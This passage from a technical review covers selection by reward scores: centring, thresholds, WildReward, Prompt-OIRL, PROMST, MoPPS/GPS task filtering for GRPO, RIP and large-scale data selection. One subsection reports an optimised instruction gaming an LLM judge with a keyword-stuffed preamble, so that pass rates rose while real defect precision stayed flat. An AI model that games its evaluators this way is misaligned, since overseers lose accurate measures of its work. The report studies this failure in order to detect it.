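The permuted condition tests whether a benefit comes from the information in the averages or merely from having a second term. All three conditions used the same base model, training data, number of updates and five random seeds. The models were trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each and tested on 1,123 other prompts. The table gives results averaged over the five seeds when each model kept 30% of the responses.

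| Parameters | Condition | Mean rating of selected responses | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 |

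At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the correct-means model were rated 0.118 points higher on average than those selected by the omitted-means model (95% interval: 0.072 to 0.160). The omitted-means model had the higher pairwise accuracy, so choosing between the models on that measure would have picked the worse one for filtering. Random selection averaged 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808. The correct-means model recovered about 52% of that gap and the omitted-means model about 39%. The correct-means model also beat both alternatives with every seed at both sizes.

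In a second experiment, the models were trained on 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and then selected from responses to the 378 HelpSteer prompts, with a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss included for comparison. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct means beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.180 points (interval 0.124 to 0.244) when filtering the pooled responses. When picking the best of four responses to each prompt, its lead was only 0.016 points, with an interval that included zero, so the two models were about equally useful for that task.

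The comparison with the other two conditions is harder to interpret in this experiment. Correct means beat permuted means by 0.078 points and omitted means by 0.060, but they also raised pairwise accuracy by 1.7 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively, so better ordering within prompts may explain part of the gain. Neither experiment trained a model larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

The choice among existing reward models seems to matter less. Choosing among nine scorers by the quality of the set each one selected, instead of by within-prompt accuracy, gained 0.040 points on held-out prompts (0.007 to 0.079). The gain disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. These prompts don't affect within-prompt accuracy, but including or excluding their responses can still improve a selection pooled across prompts.

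### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether removing the offset improves selection, using a method called reference centring. They had two small language models write twelve extra responses to each HelpSteer prompt, scored these references, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every candidate. Centring cannot change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it made the selected set worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. The set was worse at every share of responses they kept, from 10% to 70%.

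For the reward model with the largest drop in mean rating, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which accounts for the drop: 0.5 × (2.65 - 3.31) = -0.33. Across the six models, between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates, and between 28 and 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated. Centring evidently removed useful information in a prompt's average score along with the arbitrary offset.

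The result was similar for two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with losses of 0.10 and 0.22 points. Centring also worsened two quite different outcomes for most models. The first was the share of key facts included in summaries of 500 news articles, with eight summaries per article. Centring lowered this share for five of the six reward models, by up to 5.2 percentage points, and made almost no difference for the sixth. Only four of the five declines were clearly distinguishable from zero. The second outcome was the pass rate on the instruction-following prompts, which centring lowered for all six models, by 5.9 to 10.7 points. The domain, the source of the responses and the outcome all changed together across these tests, so the results cannot show which of them explains the different sizes of the losses.

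Milder corrections didn't help either. When they tuned the fraction of the reference mean to subtract on half of the prompts, the best fraction was zero for five models on both halves. For the sixth it was zero on one half and 0.1 on the other. They also fitted a formula that gave separate weights to the reference mean, m, and to a response's score relative to it:

predicted rating = a + b1 × (score - m) + b2 × m

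On the other half of the prompts, selecting responses by this prediction instead of by the raw scores changed the mean rating by between -0.011 and +0.018 points. A better correction might exist, but about 190 prompts were not enough to find it with this method.

Whether to centre also depends on what the team wants. In HelpSteer2, where each prompt has two responses, the average human rating varies little more between prompts than chance would produce. For one model, centring by subtracting the other response's score cut the share of selected responses rated below the alternative from 21% to 11%, but the mean rating of the selected set didn't rise (3.47 before, 3.44 after). Centring could therefore suit a team that wants responses that clearly beat the alternative to the same prompt. It wouldn't have helped a team that wants the highest-rated responses, and on HelpSteer it would have given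 that team lower-rated ones.

A better selected set does not necessarily train a better model. In a preliminary comparison, the same researchers filtered a training pool by raw scores and by centred scores, producing two sets that shared a little under half of their examples. They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on preferences from each set and found no difference between the resulting models. Judges preferred one to the other 51% of the time, with intervals that included 50%.

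This was a weak test, because neither set had much effect on the model. The fine-tuned models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from. In one version of the experiment, one judge gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places on at most 27% of prompts, and the other on at most 12%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the filters are equally good, and the benefit of better pooled selection for training remains unproven.

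### Fixed thresholds on new data

A support team might send a reply automatically whenever its score exceeds a fixed threshold. This also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, and it adds the risk that their meaning changes when the data change. For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the models and 32% to 33% for the sixth.

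The extra responses may have been good, since the two collections differ in who wrote the responses and how annotators rated them. But a larger share of the responses above the threshold were poor. On the prompts used to set one model's threshold, 0.4% of the responses above it were rated below 2, compared with 1.8% on the other half of HelpSteer and 8.0% on HelpSteer2. Keeping a fixed share of each new batch would control the number of responses but not their quality, because the top 30% of a poor batch may still be poor. The team would need to label some of the new responses to know where to set the threshold.

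### Attempts to put prompts on one scale

*WildReward* trained a reward model on labels for single responses to try to make its scores comparable across prompts. The labels came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified the user's reply to each response as a rejection, a correction, positive engagement or clear satisfaction, and these categories became labels from 1 to 4. About 186,000 examples remained after replies with no clear sign of approval or disapproval were discarded.

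The reward model predicts three probabilities, that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss adds up the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct answer in each case. The score is the expected label:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would change the probabilities and therefore the loss, so the offset is no longer arbitrary.

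To test whether scores can be compared across conversations, the developers used 948 held-out responses from different conversations, each labelled by whether the user reacted positively or negatively. They measured the chance that a random response with a positive reaction scored higher than a random one with a negative reaction. *WildReward* did better than reward models trained on pairs of responses. But the test favoured *WildReward*, because the test labels came from much the same automatic process as its training labels, followed by a manual check. Its advantage could also come partly from recognising which kinds of request tend to draw complaints.

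The advantage disappeared when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 8-billion-parameter version to select HelpSteer responses, whose ratings come from a different source. The selected set had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models. Centring lowered that mean by 0.165 points, a drop also within the range for the other models. The models also differ in their training data and the language models they started from, so this isn't a controlled comparison of training methods. But the result suggests that a common scale for user satisfaction need not be a better scale for helpfulness.

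Labels for single responses can also bias the offset. Users often complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, so correct refusals received low labels. *WildReward* corrected about 572 of these labels. The 4-billion-parameter version scored the correct refusal higher on 28.5% of test pairs without the correction and 90.4% with it. On harmless requests, its accuracy at scoring a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% without the correction to 72.0% with it.

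Another approach keeps the comparisons within each prompt and uses shared criteria to estimate the offset. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, developed it for ranking documents that a search engine retrieves. A judge first compares documents for the same query, which gives each a Bradley–Terry score. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. A statistical model from educational testing treats the documents as test-takers and the criteria as exam questions:

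calibrated score = t × Bradley–Terry score + a

chance of meeting a criterion = sigmoid(g × (calibrated score - b))

Each query has its own offset a and positive scale t, while each criterion has the same difficulty b and sharpness g for every query. If the documents for one query meet more criteria than expected from their Bradley–Terry scores, the fit raises that query's offset. Because t is positive, the fit never changes the order of documents within a query. The scale varied about threefold between queries on one collection, so the same gap in Bradley–Terry scores could represent a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another.

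Schmidt and colleagues checked the result by having 46 people grade documents without seeing the scores. They averaged the scores and the human grades for each query, then compared the two rankings of queries. The rank correlation was 0.538 with the original Bradley–Terry scores and 0.795 with the calibrated ones. The annotators' questions closely resembled the judge's criteria, which may have raised the agreement. Like reference centring, this method preserves the order of responses within each prompt, but it estimates the prompt's average from additional judgements instead of discarding it. Equally demanding criteria would probably be harder to write for poems, code and refund requests than for documents that all have to answer a search query.

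## Choosing instructions and training tasks by predicted success

A reward model can only score a response that already exists, so a team that uses one to compare instructions must first generate responses with each instruction. Some learned scorers skip this step by predicting from the question and the instruction alone whether the response will succeed. Developers use similar predictions to choose tasks for reinforcement learning.

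### Choosing an instruction for each question

Researchers usually look for the one instruction that works best on average. But an instruction that helps with most arithmetic problems can hurt on others, so Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, chose an instruction for each question. Their method, Prompt-OIRL, has three steps:

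1. **Collect logged results.** Researchers who benchmark instructions already run them on many questions with known answers. Each run yields a question, an instruction and a record of whether the answer was right. The logs covered six published instructions, including "Let's think step by step".
2. **Train a classifier.** The classifier, a set of decision trees, receives the question and the instruction as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). It estimates the probability of a correct answer.
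3. **Choose the highest prediction.** For a new question, the classifier scores every candidate instruction. The language model then runs once, with the highest-scored instruction.

With 110 candidate instructions, this cost about $0.0006 per question for GPT-3.5. Having GPT-3.5 answer with every instruction and check its own answers cost about $0.10.

The table compares the classifier with that self-check on questions that were not in the classifier's training data. Precision is the share of predicted successes that were actual successes.

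| Test questions | Instructions | Classifier accuracy | Classifier precision | Self-check accuracy | Self-check precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | Seen in training | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.662 | 0.664 |
| MAWPS | Unseen | 0.803 | 0.825 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| GSM8K | Seen in training | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.662 | 0.656 |
| GSM8K | Unseen | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.653 | 0.648 |

On MAWPS, a collection of simple word problems, the classifier was far more accurate than the self-check, although its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on unseen instructions. On GSM8K, whose problems take more steps, the self-check did as well as the classifier.

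### Comparing accuracy with the base rate

The GSM8K results have a suspicious feature, which is that accuracy and precision are almost equal. Let q be the share of cases in which a predictor forecasts success, P its precision, and V the share of its forecasts of failure that are right. Then:

accuracy = q × P + (1 - q) × V

Accuracy equals precision if V equals P, or if q is 1, meaning the predictor always forecasts success. In the second case, both equal the base rate (the share of answers that are right), and the forecasts cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

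The base rate also follows from the same quantities:

base rate = 1 - accuracy + q × (2P - 1)

For unseen instructions on GSM8K, this gives 0.352 + 0.296q, so the base rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A rule that always forecast success would have matched the classifier if the base rate was 65%, but at 50% the classifier would have beaten any rule that always made the same forecast by 15 points. The classifier's two figures aren't enough to determine the base rate, but the self-check has nearly the same figures, even though it works quite differently, by reading the finished answer. A base rate near 65% and two predictors that almost always forecast success would explain all of these numbers. The classifier had therefore probably learned very little about when GPT-3.5 succeeds on GSM8K.

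Accuracy and precision are also close for seen instructions on MAWPS, but the same explanation doesn't apply there. Applying the formula to the self-check's figures puts the base rate between 34% and 67%, so a constant forecast would have been right at most 67% of the time, while the classifier was right 96% of the time.

Llama 2, a weaker model, shows the opposite problem. On GSM8K with seen instructions, the classifier was less accurate than a rule that always forecasts failure, even though its accuracy was 0.73 and the self-check's was 0.21. Only 30% of its forecasts of success were right, so changing them all to forecasts of failure would have made it more accurate. The classifier could still have had some value for ranking, because 30% is higher than the base rate, which the formula puts at 27% or less.

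A highly accurate classifier could still be useless for choosing instructions if it only recognises which questions are easy under all of them. The answers produced with its chosen instructions are better evidence of its usefulness. In a test with several training instructions, Sun and colleagues report an 8.8% higher success rate than with the single instruction that had done best in training. Letting the classifier also choose instructions from outside the training set accounted for only 1.8% of improvement, so most of the gain came from matching familiar instructions to questions. When the classifier had trained on one instruction, the gain was 24.3% over always using that instruction, but some of this may reflect having more instructions to choose from.

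### Predictions that decide what to measure

A prediction can also filter candidate instructions before they are measured. This is attractive for agents because measuring one instruction means running the agent through whole tasks, each with many steps. In *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024) searched for instructions in rounds. In each round, a language model wrote new candidates using the best instructions so far and feedback on their errors from human-written rules.

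From the fourth round, a score predictor decided which candidates to test. It consisted of five copies of a small language model, each fine-tuned on a random 80% of the instructions measured so far. They predicted the share of a task's sub-goals that the agent would complete. PROMST tested a candidate only if:

mean prediction + variance of the predictions + average test error ≥ 0.8 × best score so far

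Suppose the best score so far is 0.75, which makes the threshold 0.60. A candidate with a mean prediction of 0.55, a variance of 0.01 and a test error of 0.08 reaches 0.64, so PROMST tests it. Adding the variance and test error makes PROMST more likely to test candidates whose scores are uncertain. The variance probably has little effect, though, because even a standard deviation of 0.1 between the five predictions adds only 0.01.

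Prediction errors do less harm in PROMST than in Prompt-OIRL, which uses the chosen instruction without testing it first. If a prediction is too high, PROMST wastes a test, but the test reveals the real score. If it is too low, PROMST may discard a good instruction. Across 11 agent tasks, PROMST's average improvement over competing methods ranged from 10.6% to 29.3%, depending on the language model. Those figures combine the effects of the predictor and the human-written feedback rules, so they don't show how much the predictor contributed.

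More recent instruction searches have also tried to reduce the number of trials. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes two of them. GEPA (2025) uses reflective feedback to improve instructions with fewer trials, and Naive Prompt Optimization (2026) reports competitive results from a simpler search.

The idea behind Prompt-OIRL also works for choosing a language model. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their linear predictions of average reward to choose among five language models, sending each prompt to the one with the highest predicted reward after a penalty for cost. This beat sending all prompts in a category, such as coding, to the model with the best average in that category. The arbitrary offset in reward-model scores doesn't affect the choice, because the method only compares predictions for the same prompt.

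But the predictions are less precise within a single category. For one reward model, they explained about half of the variation across all prompts but only 19% to 34% among mathematics prompts. They also forecast a reward model's score rather than a directly measured outcome. If the reward model overrates one language model's style, a router that predicts its scores accurately will send that language model too many prompts.

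### An instruction that gained on the judge alone

Running an instruction and scoring the real responses is safer than predicting its success, but only if the scores are sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a failure in a production contract-review system. A language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instruction, and a judge graded the result. Part of the grade depended on whether the agent's explanation of a defect matched a human reviewer's.

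The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. One revised instruction made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of these keywords. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The test sets were small, many with fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 13 cases and 12 of 15, so the two rates may come from different sets of cases. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, because rerunning an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case.

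Testing the instruction on new contracts would probably not have exposed the problem, because the same preamble would raise the judge's scores there too. Wahi notes that testing on new cases can reveal memorised answers but miss a shortcut that works on every case. On the largest test set, another round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 cases available to the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement generalises. The result suggests that the system had not memorised the 81 cases, but a judge also graded the held-out cases. To rule out a shortcut, the team would need an outcome that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the defect precision that stayed flat in the first example.

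### Tasks that always or never succeed

Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning requires a different rule, because the tasks with the highest predicted success are often useless for training. The reason lies in how a widely used algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares responses. For each task prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

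advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct responses get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about -0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the eight responses produce no update.

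If the policy succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong responses is:

1 - p⁸ - (1 - p)⁸

If a task's success rate is p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.01. Many methods therefore select tasks with a success rate near one half.

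Dynamic sampling generates responses for more tasks than it needs and discards the groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong. This guarantees useful groups but wastes the compute used to generate the discarded responses. A predictor could avoid this waste by estimating success before the policy generates any responses. RIP, which filters prompts for preference training, instead relies on responses that already exist.

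### Predicting success from earlier attempts

MoPPS, from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, predicts success on a task from the policy's earlier attempts at it. It keeps a count of successes, a, and a count of failures, b, both starting at 1. The estimated success rate is a/(a + b). After k new attempts with s successes, MoPPS updates the counts:

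new a = λ × a + (1 - λ) + s

new b = λ × b + (1 - λ) + k - s

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight old attempts keep. Older attempts count for less because the policy is improving. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the policy gets two of its first eight attempts right. The counts become 3 and 7, for an estimate of 30%. If it gets six of the next eight right, the counts become 8 and 6, for an estimate of 57%. If old attempts kept their full weight, the estimate would be 50%.

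To choose tasks, MoPPS draws a random success rate for each candidate from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, rather than using these estimates directly, and picks the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5. The draws vary widely for tasks with few attempts, so MoPPS sometimes picks those tasks too.

In tests on mathematics, a number game and geometry, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rose during training and stayed above 0.5. The predictions were accurate enough for MoPPS to train models with far fewer responses than dynamic sampling. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MoPPS generated 737,000 responses and dynamic sampling generated 2.93 million, and the final models were almost equally accurate. On the number game, MoPPS needed 21% as many responses.

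The predictions had to be updated as the policy changed. In one variant, Qu and colleagues estimated success rates from the original model's answers and never updated them. Training went reasonably well at first, but accuracy later fell as the policy diverged from the original model.

Another weakness of MoPPS is that it cannot use attempts at one task to predict success on another. In a large collection, most tasks have few recent attempts or none. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPS, which uses a small model to predict success from a task's embedding and the recent results on all tasks. GPS can therefore make predictions for tasks that the policy has never attempted. It also favours tasks that differ from one another and from those in the previous training batch.

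The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics tests. The two training collections came from separate experiments, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Training problems | Parameters | Random tasks | MoPPS | GPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5 billion | 48.6 | 51.8 | Not tested | 52.0 |
| MATH | 7 billion | 59.3 | 62.2 | Not tested | 62.4 |
| DeepScaler | 1.5 billion | 54.9 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
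| DeepScaler | 7 billion | 65.5 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 67.0 |

GPS needed up to 69% fewer responses than dynamic sampling and cut training time by 28% to 47%. Its predictions also had a higher rank correlation with measured success than those of MoPPS. Better prediction could explain its better final models, but so could its preference for varied tasks. When Qu and colleagues removed that preference, performance on the number game dropped substantially.

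MoPPS beat random task selection by about three points on MATH but by only about half a point on DeepScaler. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepScaler has about 40,000 problems, so MoPPS could learn little about most of them. Another is that training on random MATH problems became unstable and performance collapsed, which made the alternatives look better.

After training, the GPS predictor's predictions still correlated with success on most of the new tests, though more weakly on subjects far from its training tasks. Using the predictions to decide how many responses to sample for each question reduced computation by up to 36.4% without lowering performance.

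### Accurate predictions and better final models

A filter that needs fewer responses than dynamic sampling does not necessarily train a better model with the same compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a filter trains a better model. At each training step, their filter drew 24 mathematics problems and predicted success on each from the policy's internal state after reading the problem. It kept the six with predictions closest to 50% and added two at random. They compared this with ordinary GRPO, which trained on unfiltered problems, and gave both methods the same budget of generated tokens.

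The predictions were accurate on average. When the researchers trained on a random choice of the 24 candidates instead, the success rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the average prediction on all three models they checked. The filter also raised the share of groups with both right and wrong responses by 8 to 19 points in every setting that used the standard learning rate.

Yet it improved final accuracy for only two of six models when they trained on medium and hard problems. The gain was 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B (95% interval 1.2 to 2.1) and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.4 to 1.1). Random choice from the same candidates did not reproduce these gains, so they came from the predictions. But accuracy did not rise in the settings with the largest increases in mixed groups.

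The difficulty of the candidates for the policy mattered more. Choosing problems with predicted success near 50% shifts training towards easier problems when the candidates' average predicted success is below 50%, and towards harder ones when it is above 50%. The filter helped significantly in four of the five settings where the average was below 50% and in none of the seven where it was above 50%.

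Singh and colleagues formed this explanation after seeing some of the results, then wrote down six predictions before running new experiments. Five came true, but four of those were predictions that the filter would not help, which was the usual result anyway. The most direct test kept the model and the problems fixed and lowered the target from 50% to 25%. Compared with the original target, this reduced final accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which eliminated the filter's gain on both.

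The gains were also modest. The filter reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with about 78% as many tokens, but doubling the training budget on Qwen3-0.6B reduced its lead from 1.9 points to 0.5, with an interval that included zero. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on the same model raised accuracy by as much as the filter did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting at the doubled rate and gradually lowering it brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the filter.

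Better tuning might also narrow the leads of MoPPS and GPS over random task selection, although some of those experiments used models larger than 4 billion parameters, the largest size Singh and colleagues tested. Dynamic sampling did worse than ordinary GRPO once its discarded responses counted towards the budget, losing 1.8 points. Matching dynamic sampling with fewer responses is therefore a weaker result than it sounds when computation is the main constraint.

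### Training reward as a guide to task choice

A policy's success rate during training may be a poor basis for comparing sets of training tasks, even though teams record it anyway. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven different sets of problems and found that this success rate, the training reward, was almost unrelated to later accuracy. The correlation was -0.18 across individual runs and 0.03 across the averages for the seven sets.

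The researchers ranked about 17,000 problems by how strongly each one activates 46 attention heads, components of the network that mattered more for hard problems than for trivial ones. Three of the sets are the top, middle and bottom tenths of this ranking. The researchers compared these with a random tenth, the full collection, a tenth chosen using 46 other heads, and LIMR, which other researchers had selected from a different collection. The table shows the final training reward and the accuracy on three tests, in percent.

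| Training set | Training reward | GSM8K | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Middle activation | 0.485 | 83.5 | 20.9 | 17.1 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Strongest activation | 0.362 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Chosen with other heads | 0.296 | 85.7 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Weakest activation | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Full collection | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

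The problems with the weakest activation gave the lowest reward of any selected set but the best results on GSM8K and Minerva. They also gave the worst result on AIME 2024, a test of hard competition problems. A low reward is not a sign of a good training set either, since the full collection had the lowest reward of all and the worst result on Minerva.

The weak correlation is not very surprising, because each reward measures success on a different set of problems. Easy problems produce a high reward whether or not the policy learns anything from them. Training reward might still help compare two runs on the same problems, but this experiment did not test that.

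The activation score is not yet a dependable way to choose tasks. Choosing with the other heads worked almost as well on GSM8K, and results for the weakest-activation set varied considerably between runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ranking reversed, and the strongest-activation problems led to 65.4% accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test, compared with 62.4% for the weakest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model rarely solved the weakest-activation problems, so most of its groups contained only wrong answers and produced no update.

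## Choosing training data by score

In reinforcement learning, the choice of tasks determines which problems a policy attempts, but the policy writes its own answers. In pretraining and in fine-tuning on written responses, the model learns to imitate the selected text, so a score used to select that text has to predict how well a model will perform after training on it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models fine-tuned on two differently filtered sets, but neither set had changed the model much, so better evidence has to come from experiments in which training has a larger effect.

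### Comparing the trained models

Suppose the support team scores its 10,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring 1,000 for training. It can test whether the score helped by fine-tuning three copies of the same chatbot: one on the selected replies, one on a random 1,000, and one on all 10,000. It measures how many tickets each copy resolves. If the copy trained on the selected replies beats the one trained on random replies, the score carried useful information. If it also beats the copy trained on the full set, the team was right to discard the other 9,000, although a smaller set also means fewer training steps, which can help or hurt by itself. The team should tune the settings equally for each copy, and it should repeat the comparison because results vary with the random draw and the training run.

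Some studies compare the highest-scored examples with the lowest-scored ones, which is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with random examples. In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 prompts with responses from 19 language models and ranked the prompts by difficulty, counting a prompt as harder if a reward model gave its responses a lower average score. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts, drawn equally from groups of similar prompts. A judge then rated the model's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. The hardest prompts led to a higher average rating (6.68) than the easiest (6.26), but a slightly lower one than random prompts (6.74).

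### Why good examples can be poor training data

A score usually rates one example at a time, but an example's effect depends on the rest of the training set. Suppose training on reply A alone would raise the share of resolved tickets by 2 percentage points. Training on A2, a near copy of A, would also raise it by 2, and training on B would raise it by 1. A and A2 together might add only 2.1 points because the model learns the same thing from both, while A and B together add 3. Picking the two replies with the highest scores would then give the worse pair, even if the scores predicted all three individual effects perfectly.

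Selecting the highest-scoring examples can produce a redundant set. If replies about refunds tend to score highest, the top 1,000 may include hardly any about deliveries. Drawing equally from groups of similar prompts limits this problem, but it also means passing over some examples for lower-scoring ones from other groups.

The effect of an example also depends on the model. A model learns little from a perfect reply that it would have written anyway, and it may learn much more from an adequate reply to a question it always gets wrong. A score based only on the text therefore cannot be right for every model, or for one model throughout its training.

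### Filtering preference pairs with RIP

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, used a reward model to choose prompts for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains on pairs of responses and makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 responses and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scored response became the chosen one in the pair, and the lowest-scored became the rejected one. Their filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), kept a prompt only if it met three conditions:

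- The rejected response scored above the median for rejected responses.
- The rejected response was longer than the median.
- The gap between the chosen and rejected scores was below the median.

RIP assumes that a model has to guess at what an unclear prompt means, so some of the 64 responses will be poor and the scores will vary widely. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, but it remains in the rejected response's own score. RIP therefore relies partly on scores being comparable across prompts.

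The filter kept 4,538 prompts, or 23%. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed on three tests after training on different selections. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is a win rate adjusted for response length.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Rated useful by a judge | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
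| Chosen and rejected responses share many words | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP scored 9.4 points higher than unfiltered training on AlpacaEval 2, 5.2 higher on Arena-Hard and 4.1 higher on WildBench. The paper's abstract reports larger gains on the last two, 8.7 and 9.9 points, than its results table does. When Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool down to 20,000 prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 58.5%, about 10 points higher than with 20,000 unfiltered prompts, so the improvement did not come simply from training on less data. Filtering with the same thresholds also raised the win rate of the larger Llama 3.3 70B from 54.3% to 67.7%.

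Language models judged all three tests, so the gains reflect those judges' preferences rather than users' preferences or the correctness of the answers. ArmoRM scored the training responses but did not judge the final tests, so the gains are at least not peculiar to that reward model. A bias towards long answers doesn't explain the AlpacaEval 2 result, since responses were slightly shorter after RIP than after unfiltered training. On Arena-Hard, however, RIP's lead over the two other filters in the table was well within the margin of error.

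Some of RIP's benefit may come from avoiding extreme response pairs rather than from removing bad prompts. Yu and colleagues also kept every prompt and replaced the lowest-scored response with one at the 25th percentile. This gained 2.8 points on Arena-Hard and 3.0 on WildBench, more than half of RIP's gains on those tests, but nothing on AlpacaEval 2.

The filter also worked on HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. The best version of the filter there did not use the ratings, but kept the half of the prompts with the longer rejected responses. This did better in validation than keeping the half with the higher-rated rejected responses. Researchers should test a simple rule such as length before attributing a filter's success to a quality score.

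RIP may have side effects that the three tests could not detect. GPT-4 refused at least once in three attempts on 12% of the original WildChat prompts, and RIP discarded all of them, probably because refusals tend to be short and low-scoring. A model trained on the remaining prompts is not trained to refuse. Yu and colleagues left safety tests to future work.

### Selecting from millions of examples

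RIP chose among tens of thousands of prompts, but developers often fine-tune on hundreds of thousands of examples or more. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. They mostly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and measured it on seven tests, six of which check answers without a judge. They compared random selection with these scorers:

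- **Perplexity** measures how improbable an example is according to the base model. One version selected the most improbable examples and another selected those in the middle.
- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD)** divides the model's loss on the response given the prompt by its loss on the response alone. A high ratio means that the prompt does little to make the response more predictable.
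- **LESS** uses gradients to estimate how training on an example would affect performance on a target task.
- **Embedding similarity** compares each example with a few examples of the target task. They tried two embedding models, GTR and NV-Embed.
- **RDS+** makes the same kind of comparison using the internal states of the model they planned to train.

None of these is a reward model or a judge, so the results don't show whether selection by reward would work at this scale. The table gives the average result over the seven tests. Each test had its own training set in the first two columns of results, but all seven shared one set in the last column. Balanced random selection draws equally from the pool's sources.

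| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
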